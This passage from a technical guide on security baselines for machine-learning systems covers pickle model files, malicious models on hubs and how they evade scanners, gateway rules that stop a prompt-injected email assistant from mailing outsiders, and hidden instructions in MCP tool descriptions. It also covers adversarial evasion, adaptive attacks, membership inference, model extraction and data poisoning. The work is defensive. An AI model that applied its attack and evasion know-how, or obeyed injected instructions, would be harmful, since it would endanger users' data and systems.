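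| scikit-learn | pickle, joblib, cloudpickle | Skops or ONNX | With Skops, a person reviews unfamiliar object types; ONNX does not support many scikit-learn models |
| XGBoost | pickle | JSON or UBJSON | Some training settings need a separate file |
| Keras | `safe_mode=False` and old whole-model HDF5 files | Weights-only files, or `safe_mode=True` | The version has fixes for known flaws |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel files from untrusted sources | Checkpoints | The model's code comes from a trusted source |

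With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch still reads pickle files, but it uses a restricted reader that accepts only arrays of numbers and simple values. Banning pickle altogether requires a stricter rule.

The condition for Keras matters because Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in model-loading methods that developers present as secure. Each flaw let an attacker use a model file to run any code they chose. Two became the first CVEs against Keras's safe mode. Their survey of practitioners also found that names and documentation emphasizing security lead people to trust these settings. A rule should therefore give a minimum library version beside the setting, and someone has to raise that version when a new flaw appears.

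*PickleBall* (2025), which tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, found that downloads of pickle models were still rising. Repositories that offer a model in both pickle and safetensors accounted for 1.7 billion downloads a month. Owners often keep the pickle copy for older software, so a server may load it even though the repository also has a safer copy. A check has to read the file's contents, because a name ending in `.bin` can belong to several formats, some of them pickle.

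#### Malicious files on model hubs

For *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 they scanned on Hugging Face. They describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One opened a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker and accept commands. The model had been online for three days and had 108 downloads when they detected it, though a download doesn't mean that anyone loaded the file. The other gathered information about the victim's computer and sent it out.

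That is about one malicious model in 3,500, and far fewer if we count only the two serious cases. Of the 41, existing scanners detected 29 per cent (ModelScan), 56 per cent (PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses in its own checks), 80 per cent (Fickling) and 93 per cent (ModelAudit). These percentages may be too high for all four scanners, because the total includes only files that Ali and Case's own tool detected.

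The older scanners read a file without running it and mostly look for functions on a list of dangerous ones. An attacker can use an equivalent function that is not on the list, or pack the file in an archive format that the scanner can't open. The scanners are public, so the attacker can test different versions of a file against them before uploading one.

Ali and Case's tool, ModelShield, loads and runs the model in a separate process with limits on its memory and computing time. It records each request the process makes to the operating system, determines whether the model or the surrounding library caused it, and compares the model's requests with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. The tool detected all 29 published evasion methods Ali and Case tried, and half of its scans finished within 12.3 seconds. It can miss code that doesn't run during the scan, such as code triggered only by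 a particular input.

Scanning is therefore a useful second defence, but a baseline should first rule out formats that can hold code. For organisations that can't give up pickle, a list of permitted functions is a possible compromise. Ali and Case report that PickleBall's version blocked the malicious files in its evaluation but failed to load a fifth of the harmless models.

The employer's résumé classifier could well be a scikit-learn model that in-house staff saved with joblib. Even if the staff are trustworthy, anyone who can write to the model's folder can run code on the server. Converting the model to ONNX, if the conversion works, removes that route.

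### Hashes, signatures and versions

ETSI already requires developers to publish hashes of their model components. However, someone who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash beside it. NSA recommends that organisations keep the hashes in a secure vault, separate from the models. The server should compute the file's hash each time it loads the file, and should not start if the result differs from the stored value.

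A digital signature also ties the file to whoever holds the signing key. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, discusses how to extend Sigstore, a tool for signing software, to machine learning. A signature is only useful if the rule also lists whose signatures count, because whoever uploaded the reverse shell could have added a valid signature too.

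Microsoft's Azure cloud can enforce such a list. An administrator enters the approved models and publishers and sets a policy to "Deny", and Azure then blocks deployment of anything else. Microsoft suggests testing the policy by trying to deploy one approved and one unapproved model. The policy was still in preview when Microsoft described it.

If a configuration specifies the `latest` model or library instead of an exact version number, two servers that start a week apart may run different software, and test results for one may not hold for the other. A customer renting a model should request a dated version if the provider offers one, and ask for notice before the provider withdraws it.

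Fixed versions can also become outdated. On Azure, Microsoft gives a new computing instance the latest system image but doesn't update it afterwards, so the customer has to recreate the instance or install the patches. A baseline should specify both the version and its maximum age for every fixed component. NSA advises a full evaluation, including security tests, before redeploying a changed model.

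### Access to the model server

Most programs that serve a model accept requests over a network, and the address they listen on determines which computers can connect. A rule for the employer's server could read as follows:

| Part | Model server listening address |
|---|---|
| Applies to | A self-hosted model server with an authenticating gateway on the same machine |
| Setting | The address on which the server accepts requests |
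| Default | Depends on the product; the guide for each product must state it |
| Required value | `127.0.0.1` or its IPv6 equivalent, `::1` |
| Reason | Only programs on the same machine can connect to this address. Outside requests must pass through the gateway, which checks credentials, applies the query limit and writes the log. |
| Check | While the server is running, run `ss -ltn` on the host and find every line with the server's port. If any line shows a local address other than `127.0.0.1` or `[::1]`, this is a finding. |
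| Fix | Set the listening address to `127.0.0.1` in the server's start-up configuration and restart it. If the server runs in a container, publish its port on `127.0.0.1` only. |
| Severity | High |
| Permitted deviation | If the gateway is on another machine, use a private address and a firewall rule that admits only the gateway. Record both. |

An assessor can run this check without knowing anything about the classifier, and the rule would be just as valid for a language model or a database.

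The gateway needs its own rule, because a server that accepts only local connections is still open to everyone if the gateway forwards every request. H2O MLOps, a platform for running predictive models, provides an example of possible values. Its *Recommended Secure Configuration (RSC) guidance* lists four authentication options for requests to a deployed model: none, a plain-text passphrase, a hashed passphrase, or a token from a login service. It recommends either of the last two. A scanner can check which of the four is active.

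The next setting in the same guide, a "strong, unique passphrase" for each deployment, is harder to check. The platform keeps only a hash, so an assessor can't read the passphrase to judge its strength. An author could avoid this problem by requiring tokens or software-generated passphrases of a fixed length.

### Query limits and output scores

The period of a query limit matters as much as the number of queries. A limit of ten queries a minute allows 14,400 a day and more than five million a year. The limit should also apply to the customer as a whole, or an attacker can get around it by creating more access keys.

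No published query limit suits every model, but the baseline's author can base one on tests of the model's behaviour. Suppose testers with 1,000 trial payments failed to get more than the permitted share of fraud past a bank's detector. That result doesn't cover an attacker with 50,000 trial payments, so the bank should block an account before it reaches 1,000. The NSA also recommends watching for repetitive or very frequent inputs, which may reveal an attack spread over several accounts.

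The amount of detail in each answer also matters because the attacker in Song and colleagues' experiments used the classifier's confidence to recognise training pictures. NSA advises that interfaces return only the minimum data a task requires, to make it harder to reconstruct training data from the outputs. The recruiter needs a ranked list of applicants but not their exact scores, and the applicants don't need scores. Some language-model interfaces can return the probability of each word the model considered. This feature should be switched off in products that don't use it.

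Hiding scores is only a partial defence, because an attacker who sees just the final label can still change an input gradually and note when the label changes. This takes more queries, which is another reason to set the two limits together.

### Logs, identities and outbound connections

Experts disagree about how much to log. NSA recommends logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, which covers connections between models and tools, recommends logging identifiers rather than sensitive content. For the email assistant, following NSA's advice literally would create a second copy of the company's confidential mail, which a thief could steal instead of the original. If the logs held only identifiers, an investigator could see that the assistant sent a message but not which email contained the instruction to send it.

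The company could put identifiers in the ordinary log and keep the full text in a separate, encrypted store that only investigators can open and that deletes entries after 30 days. The 30-day limit is a judgement, like the maximum password age in a server guide, but a scanner can check that it is set.

Separate accounts are especially useful for the résumé classifier, which the employer retrains on interview results. The training job needs an account that can read those results and save a candidate model. A second account moves approved candidates into use, and the server's account can only read the weights. Someone who breaks into the server program then can't replace the model, and someone who takes over only the training job can't put a tampered version into use without approval. An agent also needs its own account. Microsoft recommends short-lived tokens with limited scope for agents'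 access to their functions. A token for one employee's mailbox shouldn't open anyone else's, and an assessor can check this by trying to open another mailbox with it.

Both of the real-world malware samples that Ali and Case found depended on outbound connections. A firewall that allows connections only to approved destinations would normally have stopped the reverse shell from reaching its operator and the stolen information from leaving. The malicious code would still have run, so the organisation would still have to clean or replace the machine. Once the résumé server has its model, it has no reason to contact the internet, so its list of approved destinations can be empty. Name lookups need the same restriction, since an attacker can hide data in the names a computer looks up.

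### An agent's tools

CIS has a principle for agents that an author can turn into settings: "a model request is not an authorization decision". The model may ask to send a message, but a separate gateway decides whether the message goes out. Prompt injection can change what the model asks for. It can't change the gateway's list of permitted recipients, provided the model has no way to edit that list. A rule for the email assistant could look like this:

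| Part | Recipients of the assistant's messages |
|---|---|
| Applies to | An email assistant whose tool calls all pass through a gateway |
| Setting | The list of permitted recipient domains in the gateway's policy for the mail tool |
| Default | Depends on the product; the guide for each product must state it |
| Required value | The company's own domain and nothing else, with exact matching |
| Reason | A hidden instruction in an incoming email may make the assistant try to send confidential text to an attacker. The gateway must refuse whatever the assistant asks. |
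| Check | Read the policy in force. If the list is missing or contains any other domain, this is a finding. In the gateway's trial mode, request a message to an outside test address, first as the main recipient and then as a copy and a blind copy. If the gateway approves any of them, this is a finding. |
| Fix | Replace the list with the company's domain and reload the policy. Remove any credential that lets the assistant reach the mail server without the gateway. |
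| Severity | High |
| Permitted deviation | An outside recipient, if an employee approves that exact message and recipient. Record each approval. |

Exact matching is necessary because an attacker can register another domain that contains the company's name. Trial mode is necessary because DISA doesn't allow a check to change anything on the system, and a real test message would do so whenever the rule failed. Even when the rule works, a message to an employee leaves the company if that employee automatically forwards mail to a private account, and only a look at the mail system would reveal the forwarding.

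A baseline also needs a rule for the list of tools. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which a server lists the tools it offers to an agent. The server's operator can later add or change tools, and CIS warns that a previously safe server can suddenly offer dangerous functions this way. It advises organisations to record the approved tools, detect any change and deny new tools by default. An assessor could compare a hash of the current list with a hash of the approved one. Both hashes should cover the tools' descriptions, because the model reads them and an attacker could hide an instruction there.

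### What cloud providers' baselines check

Organisations that run models in a public cloud can get many of these checks ready-made. Microsoft's security baseline for Azure Machine Learning lists whether Azure supports each security feature, whether it is on by default, and who has to configure it. Encryption and central login are on by default, but private networking and detailed resource logs are off. Public network access is also open by default, so the service is reachable from the internet until the customer disables it. Microsoft warns that the document follows an older version of its general benchmark and may be out of date.

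Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a set of automated rules, called a conformance pack, for organisations that run their own models on its machines. AWS's *Document History* dates it to 20 March 2026, along with three related packs. *Security and Governance Best Practices for Self-Hosted AI/ML* describes it as a baseline of security configurations for AI that runs on AWS computing, storage and networking. AWS expects customers to use it with one of the other packs, which covers the supporting infrastructure, so checking against the self-hosted pack alone would be incomplete.

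Such rules may have little to do with the model. Another AWS collection, the *AI Security Best Practices standard in Security Hub CSPM*, lists 20 checks for Amazon's managed AI services. Four of them cover jobs that measure data quality, model quality, model bias and explainability. These four check only whether the job runs on an isolated network, so a job that found severe bias would pass if it ran on one.

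These checks are very similar in form to server rules. One of AWS's *Security Hub CSPM controls for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* requires agents to run in a private network. It has high severity, takes no parameters and runs whenever someone changes the agent's configuration. Classmethod, a Japanese IT company, tried the collection and reports in *I Tried Automatically Detecting AI Assets* that it is off by default. Classmethod counted 31 checks, 11 more than AWS's own list contains, although both give the version as 1.0.0. A supplier who reports a full pass should therefore attach the list of checks.

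FedRAMP, the US government's programme for certifying cloud services, requires each provider to write its own configuration guide instead of prescribing values for the settings (*Secure Configuration Guide*, 2026). The requirement took effect on 1 March 2026, with a grace period until 1 July. The provider's guide must explain how to set up, use and close the most powerful administrator accounts, and how the settings that only those accounts can change affect security. FedRAMP recommends secure defaults and a machine-readable version of the guide but doesn't require either. Its rules don't mention machine-learning models.

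The H2O guide is one provider's response to FedRAMP. It has 15 numbered entries, two of which nearly duplicate others. Most entries give a recommended value, a default, an explanation and instructions for changing the setting, which makes the guide the closest of these documents to a traditional hardening guide. One entry recommends turning on monitoring, which is off by default, but this monitoring covers the model's health and gradual changes in its data. The guide has no entry for evasion or poisoning.

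Microsoft has started to go further with a new version of its general benchmark. *Announcing Microsoft cloud security benchmark v2 (public preview)* (JimCheng, 2025) introduced it on 12 November 2025, and by Microsoft's count it contains seven recommendations on AI. They include filters for prompts and outputs, system prompts that tell the model to resist manipulation, and the least possible access for an agent's functions. Microsoft rates the filters and system prompts as "must have" and recommends attacking the model to test them. It also suggests measuring how often unsafe outputs get through but, like ETSI, sets no maximum rate.

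### What a full pass would tell an assessor

If the résumé classifier passes every rule, the assessor knows that the server runs the approved file, that the file's format can't contain a program, and that applicants can reach the model only through the application form. If someone replaced the model last month, the logs should show which account did it. But the approved model may have been trained on falsified interview results, and its file's hash and signature would still be correct. The assessor also doesn't know what percentage of résumés with invisible keywords reach the shortlist. It could be 1 per cent or 60 per cent, and the employer's limit was 5 per cent.

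A pass means more for the email assistant, because some of the rules limit what a hijacked model can do. The assessor can be fairly confident that the assistant won't send customers fraudulent bank details or forward merger plans to a stranger, even if it follows every hostile instruction it reads. It could still send the payroll department a convincing false message, and no setting on the list shows how often it would.

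The company can use the pass to recalculate its attack limit. The limit of 0.27 per cent was based on an average loss of €40,000 per successful attack. If messages to outsiders caused most of that loss and the gateway now blocks them, the average might fall to €4,000. The company could then tolerate ten successes a year for the same expected loss, and the limit would rise to about 2.7 per cent. The company would still have to test whether the assistant meets the new limit.

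## Measured requirements for predictive models

An employer that wants to know how many applicants can trick its résumé classifier needs someone to attack it and count the successes. The count depends on what the tester may change, how hard they try, and which cases are included. Much of the research on evasion uses image classifiers, so its measures need adapting for résumés.

### Robust accuracy and what it costs

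*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the percentage of all test inputs that a model labels correctly and that an attack fails to make it mislabel. This percentage can't be interpreted without a perturbation budget, which is the largest change the attacker may make. Song and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. Other budgets limit the combined size of all the changes or the number of pixels the attacker may change.

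RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers by robust accuracy. It attacks each model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts a picture as safe only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports results for a face classifier with a privacy defence that show why several attacks are needed. The classifier labelled 95 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, 88.8 per cent under an attack that only observes the model's outputs, and 0.9 per cent under an attack that uses its weights. Its robust accuracy against all four attacks together was zero. A supplier who had run only the output-based attack could have truthfully reported 88.8 per cent.

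The best results on the ranking come from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024), which modified models that already had adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared these and 183 other robust models with ordinary ones. The table's last column is calculated from the two columns for the robust model.

| Test pictures | Budget per colour value | Robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered pictures | Best ordinary model, unaltered pictures | Share of correct answers the attacks overturn |
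|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 8 steps of 255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 8 steps of 255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | 4 steps of 255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% | 21.2% |

These records improved on the previous ones by 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the ranking has changed little recently.

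Robustness costs ordinary accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, the record holder is wrong 6.4 per cent of the time and the best ordinary model 0.5 per cent, which is about thirteen times as many mistakes. Part of that gap exists because the two models have different designs. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the average loss was still about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. (The matching comparison for the CIFAR-100 record holder looks wrong. It implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34 per cent, which is the figure Bunzel uses for that design on CIFAR-10.)

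A requirement for evasion therefore needs two limits, a minimum robust accuracy under a stated budget and a minimum accuracy on unaltered inputs. Without the second, a supplier could deliver a model that resists attacks but performs poorly on ordinary inputs. An author also can't require more robustness than the models in the table achieve. If the résumé employer's 5 per cent limit applied to an image classifier under these budgets, no model on the ranking would meet it, and the owner would have to add human review or keep strangers from submitting pictures.

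The budget also matters because a model trained against one kind of change may do poorly against another. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, ran ten RobustBench models through three kinds of budget and claims that this exposes failures that testing with a single kind misses. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* attacks models from the ranking with changes of any size to as few as 20 pixels, which the ranking's own budget doesn't allow. A requirement should name every kind of change a real attacker could make, and the supplier should report the worst result.

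### Defences that only seemed to work

A robust accuracy figure is an upper limit on a model's accuracy under attack, because it covers only the attacks somebody tried. A better attack can only lower the figure, and the history of the field gives good reason to expect one.

Most strong attacks on a classifier use its gradient, the calculation of which small input changes will increase the model's error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that one leading conference had just accepted. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradient. Some added a step for which no useful gradient exists, and others added randomness. This made attacks fail without removing the inputs that fooled the model. With attacks that worked around the disruption, the team cut accuracy to zero for four of the seven defences, and to 5, 9 and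 55 per cent for the others. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on disrupting the gradient, kept 47 per cent accuracy.

The field responded by asking for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Researchers tested almost no new defences this way in 2017, but nearly all of them by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own inventors. Most of the defences added no robustness. For these tests, the inventors had often reused an attack designed for an older defence. All the inventors agreed that the new attacks worked, except one group that never replied.

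People who build defences now test them more carefully. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes an add-on for robust classifiers and warns that a naive test would overstate its security, because the add-on makes sudden jumps that confuse gradient-based attacks. Wang therefore also attacks it through several stand-in models. This is good practice, but the inventors whose defences Tramèr and colleagues broke had also designed their own tests. The record holder on RobustBench calls for the same caution, because its method replaces small variations in the model's internal values with their average, which makes the gradient there zero. One of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients, which gives some protection against a misleading score, but a buyer should still ask for an adaptive test.

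Adaptive testing is hard to write into a baseline. *RobustBench* describes it as very time-consuming and impossible to standardise, so the benchmark's maintainers run AutoAttack on every model, accept only certain kinds of model, and invite outsiders to contribute adaptive results. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive testing cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all 13 defences they studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can break such defences by themselves. If models learn to do this reliably, adaptive tests will become much cheaper for both buyers and attackers.

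An assessor can at least check a test report for signs that the attacks were failing for the wrong reason. Athalye and colleagues list several, and most of them work as yes-or-no checks:

- With no limit on the changes, the attack should succeed every time.
- A larger budget should produce more successes.
- An attacker who can read the weights should do at least as well as one who can't.
- Attacks that take many small steps should beat attacks that take one.
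- Random guessing should not find successful inputs that the gradient-based attack missed.

A report that fails any of these checks has probably overstated the model's robustness. Because a report may pass them all and still have missed something, it should also have to state who designed the attacks, how long they worked, and which attempts failed.

### Certificates of robustness

Certified robustness is meant to end this contest with a proof that no change to a particular input within a certain distance can alter the model's answer, whatever method the attacker uses. The most widely applicable technique is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its exact guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

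The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has an ordinary classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. A small malicious change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and a slight shift can move only a limited share of the copies from one label to another. If the winning label leads by enough, it must still win after the shift. The guaranteed distance, or radius, is

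R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the winning label's share of noisy copies, and p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 80 per cent becomes 0.84.

Suppose σ is 0.5, the winning label gets at least 80 per cent of the copies, and no other label gets more than 10 per cent. Then R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.53. The radius R measures the combined size of all the pixel changes, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. No attack within that radius can change the answer, whether it changes one pixel by about 135 steps of 255 or a hundred pixels by about 13 steps each.

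Cohen and colleagues call the share of test pictures that the system labels correctly, with a sufficient radius, its certified accuracy. On ImageNet they reached these figures:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

RobustBench allows an attacker to move every colour value of an ImageNet picture by 4 steps. That is a combined change of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. So certified accuracy and RobustBench scores aren't interchangeable, even for the same pictures.

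Results have improved since 2019. Developers now often clean the noisy copies with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits this approach with state-of-the-art performance. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports even better certified accuracy after training the classifier to cope with the cleaning model's errors. But according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing still certifies only against small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

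The amount of computation is another obstacle. The system can only estimate the label shares by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that the error rate is usually below 0.1 per cent, which takes thousands to tens of thousands of model runs per picture, and calls even that rate unsuitable for security-critical uses. That standard seems too strict for the employer, who tolerates far more frequent errors elsewhere. *LipNeXt* uses one of a family of methods that limit how quickly a model's output can change as its input changes. Their guarantees are certain and need no sampling, but the developer has to build the model for them from the start.

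Buyers can also misread a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that it gives the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It doesn't guarantee that the present label is right, or that nobody has already altered the input. An altered picture can receive a certificate for its wrong label. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer with the same confidence receives a certificate for every input, though it is useless. Attackers can use certificates to learn where not to search, so the system shouldn't show certificates to strangers.

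A baseline that uses certificates should set a minimum certified accuracy on test data with known labels, rather than a minimum number of certificates. It should also specify the radius and the permitted error rate, and state that the certificate applies to the smoothed system, so the supplier can't certify that system and deploy the faster, unsmoothed one.

### Budgets for résumés, payments and malware

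Limiting changes to 8 steps per colour value works for pictures because a person usually sees the same picture before and after. The limit is a rough stand-in for "the content hasn't changed". For most other predictive models, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the content is the same.

The size of an edit to a résumé doesn't determine whether it changes the meaning or whether a recruiter can see it. Deleting the word "not" is a small edit that can reverse a sentence, and adding two hundred keywords in white type on a white background is a large edit that the recruiter can't see. Words also have no equivalent of changing a pixel's value by 8 steps out of 255, because there are no intermediate steps between "nurse" and "welder".

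The numbers describing a payment have different units, and a thief controls only some of them. The thief can easily shift the time of a transfer by six hours but may be unable to change the age of the account. The thief's goal also limits the changes, since a one-cent payment would get past the detector but wouldn't be worth stealing. Malware is constrained differently, because its author can add megabytes of unused data without affecting what the program does, but one wrong byte in the working part may stop it running.

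For these systems, an author can replace the budget with rules that list the fields or features the attacker can change, state what must stay true after the change, and limit the attacker's attempts or costs. Altered malware, for example, must still do its damage when testers run it on an isolated machine. For payments, testers could measure how much of a stolen €10,000 gets through, because a thief who gets 40 small payments past the detector but loses one large one may still have failed.

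An edited résumé must describe the same qualifications as the original. Recruiters who don't know which version is which can check this on a sample. The permitted edits could include hidden text, rewording, a new order of sections, and phrases copied from the job advertisement. An invented degree would not count, because it can fool a human recruiter too, and the employer has to catch it by checking references.

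Robust accuracy counts an input as broken if any permitted change works, which suits an attacker with unlimited practice, but an applicant usually submits one version and can't see the score. The testers should therefore report the success rate both when they choose the best edit for each résumé and when they apply the single most effective trick to all of them. The second rate is closer to what would happen if a trick spread online, and the employer's 5 per cent limit applies to it. The first shows how much worse things could get if a coaching business learned to tailor its edits.

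This kind of test has no equivalent of a certificate, because smoothing proves something about distances between lists of numbers, and the employer's rule is about what a résumé means to a reader. The test shows only how the model responds to the tricks the testers listed.

### Membership inference

The other measures concern secrets and training data. Membership inference against the résumé classifier could reveal to someone's current employer that they applied for another job.

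Song and colleagues measured this risk by the attacker's average accuracy, which was almost 76 per cent in the worst case, but an average can overstate or understate the risk.

An attack's average accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose a test includes 5,000 people whose records were in the training data and 5,000 whose records were not. One attack has a 50.5 per cent chance of being right about each person. A second attack identifies 100 of the people in the training data with certainty and guesses about the rest. It gets those 100 right plus about half of the remaining 9,900, so its average accuracy is also 50.5 per cent. Only the second attack gives an attacker useful information about individuals, because it exposes those 100 people.

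Accuracy can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Suppose an attack identifies who was in the training data with 76 per cent accuracy, for members and non-members alike. If an attacker tries it on 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the data, it would correctly flag 76 people and wrongly flag 2,376. About 97 per cent of those flagged would not have been in the data.

A better measure is the attack's true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack flags as being in it. The false-positive rate is the share of people outside the training data whom it flags. A requirement can set the false-positive rate at 0.1 per cent and limit the true-positive rate at that point. Random guessing would give 0.1 per cent for both. In the invented test, the second attack has a true-positive rate of at least 2 per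 cent, twenty times what guessing would achieve, so the model would fail the requirement.

The testers need records that were in the training data and comparable ones that were not. If the applicants left out of training all applied a year later than the rest, the attack may only learn to recognise newer résumés. The simplest solution is for the employer to set aside a random sample of applicants before training. The sample has to be large, because 0.1 per cent of 1,000 applicants is one person.

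The result is again an upper limit on safety. A tester who trains comparison models, some with a given record and some without it, will usually find more than a tester who only looks for confident answers. The requirement should specify which method the tester used.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

For membership inference there is a proof that works for any type of data. Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the outcome of training. A training method has this property if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible outcomes,

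probability of that outcome with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and e is about 2.718. When ε is 0, the record makes no difference. Methods for training neural networks usually add a small term, δ, to the right-hand side, which allows the guarantee to fail slightly. Developers normally keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

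The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference, because "the attacker flags this person" is one of the possible outcomes. Leaving δ aside, the true-positive rate can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, that gives:

| Epsilon | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
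| 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% |
| 8 | 2,981 | Over 99.9% |

With an epsilon of 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one in 1,000 outsiders as being in the training data can correctly flag fewer than three in 1,000 of the people who are in it. This limit holds for every attack, including those not yet invented. With an epsilon of 8, the proof rules out almost nothing at that false-positive rate. Real attacks on such a model may still perform poorly, but the employer would have to measure that.

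An author can also derive the limit on ε from the harm the employer can tolerate. If that is a true-positive rate of at most 1 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, e^ε can be at most 10, so ε can be at most 2.3.

NIST's SP 800-226, its 2025 guide to evaluating claims of differential privacy, treats epsilon as one part of a guarantee that also depends on what counts as a single unit of data, whether the software is correct, and how well the organisation protects the raw data. It doesn't prescribe a single value of epsilon. If the employer's guarantee covers each résumé with an epsilon of 1, the guarantee for someone who applied three times could be as weak as an epsilon of 3. Twelve monthly rounds of retraining on the same records, each with an epsilon of 1, could add up to 12, although more careful accounting often gives a lower total.

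A requirement that specifies only "epsilon of 2 or less" is incomplete. It should also specify the unit, the value of δ, and the period over which the total must stay within the limit. It should require an attack test as well, which can expose a faulty implementation. If a supplier claims an epsilon of 1 and testers reach a true-positive rate of 5 per cent at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the real epsilon must be at least 3.9, and either the software or the accounting is wrong.

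Differential privacy lowers accuracy because the noise that hides one record also hides some of what the model should learn. It can also make evasion easier, so the employer needs to repeat the evasion test on the classifier trained with differential privacy.

### Copying a model

The natural measure of extraction is fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. Fidelity differs from the copy's accuracy because a faithful copy also repeats the original's mistakes.

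Fidelity should be compared with the agreement achievable without queries. If the classifier rejects 90 per cent of applicants, a program that rejects everybody agrees with it 90 per cent of the time without querying it. Testers should therefore train a rival model on public data alone, measure how often it agrees with the original, and report how much the queries increase agreement. They should also test many résumés close to the cut-off, where chance agreement is least likely.

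The result should be a curve of fidelity against the number of queries, because a single point can mislead. Some models can be copied with very few queries. A scorer that adds up 200 weighted features has 201 unknown numbers, counting a constant, and if it returns exact scores, 201 well-chosen queries are enough to calculate them all. Copying the same scorer might take many thousands of queries if it returned only "yes" or "no". The limit on queries and the detail of the answers both have to match the conditions of the test.

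The employer doesn't sell its classifier, so it loses little if someone merely copies it. But a coaching business could use the copy to find edits that get its clients past the original. The share of edits developed on the copy that also work on the original is therefore more useful to the employer than the copy's fidelity. A company that sells its model's predictions would care about fidelity, and about whether the queries cost the thief less than training a model from scratch.

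As with evasion, the test measures only one method of copying. A more efficient method would need fewer queries to copy the model equally well, so an author should leave a margin between the tested number of queries and the number that customers may send.

### Poisoned training data

To measure the effect of poisoning, testers corrupt a known share of the training data, retrain the model, and record the damage. They repeat this for several shares, such as 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent, and with several random starts, because even training runs on clean data differ slightly.

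An attacker may want to do one of two kinds of damage, and each needs its own measurement. Some attackers want to make the model worse in general, which testers can measure as a fall in accuracy. Others want it to favour particular inputs and otherwise work normally. For example, a recruiter who wanted to help graduates of one college could falsify their interview results, and the classifier's overall accuracy might not change. Testers would have to measure how many more of those graduates reach the shortlist.

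The number of records the attacker controls is often easier to picture than a percentage. If the employer holds 1,000 interviews a year and one recruiter conducts 50, that recruiter controls 5 per cent of the new training data. The requirement can then set a limit on how much any single recruiter could raise a chosen group's shortlist rate.

Certified defences also exist against falsified training records. In one approach, the developer divides the records into separate groups, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. A falsified record can affect only the model trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote. If 101 models vote 70 to 31, an attacker would have to switch 20 votes to change the result, so no 19 falsified records can change that decision.

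This guarantee needs a lot of data. To withstand the recruiter's 50 falsified results, the employer would need at least 101 models that all agree. A year's interviews would provide about ten examples for each, which would leave the models nearly worthless. With 11 models, each would have about 90 examples, but even a unanimous vote would tolerate only five falsified records. The method suits organisations that have millions of records and face an attacker who can falsify relatively few of them.

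The guarantee also means only that the falsified records didn't change the vote, which could still be wrong. It covers only an attacker who can alter records, not a supplier who tampers with the training program, as in the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

For most organisations, controls on the data will improve security more than a certificate will. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (Breier, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) suggests asking whether the data came from trustworthy sources, whether anyone checked its integrity, and whether authorised staff labelled it. The framework combines answers to many such questions into weighted scores for confidentiality, integrity and availability. An employer could use the questions without the scores, because in a weighted average a strong answer on storage can hide a weak one on labelling. For the résumé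 classifier, a second person could check a random sample of interview results before each retraining.

### A specimen requirement for the résumé classifier

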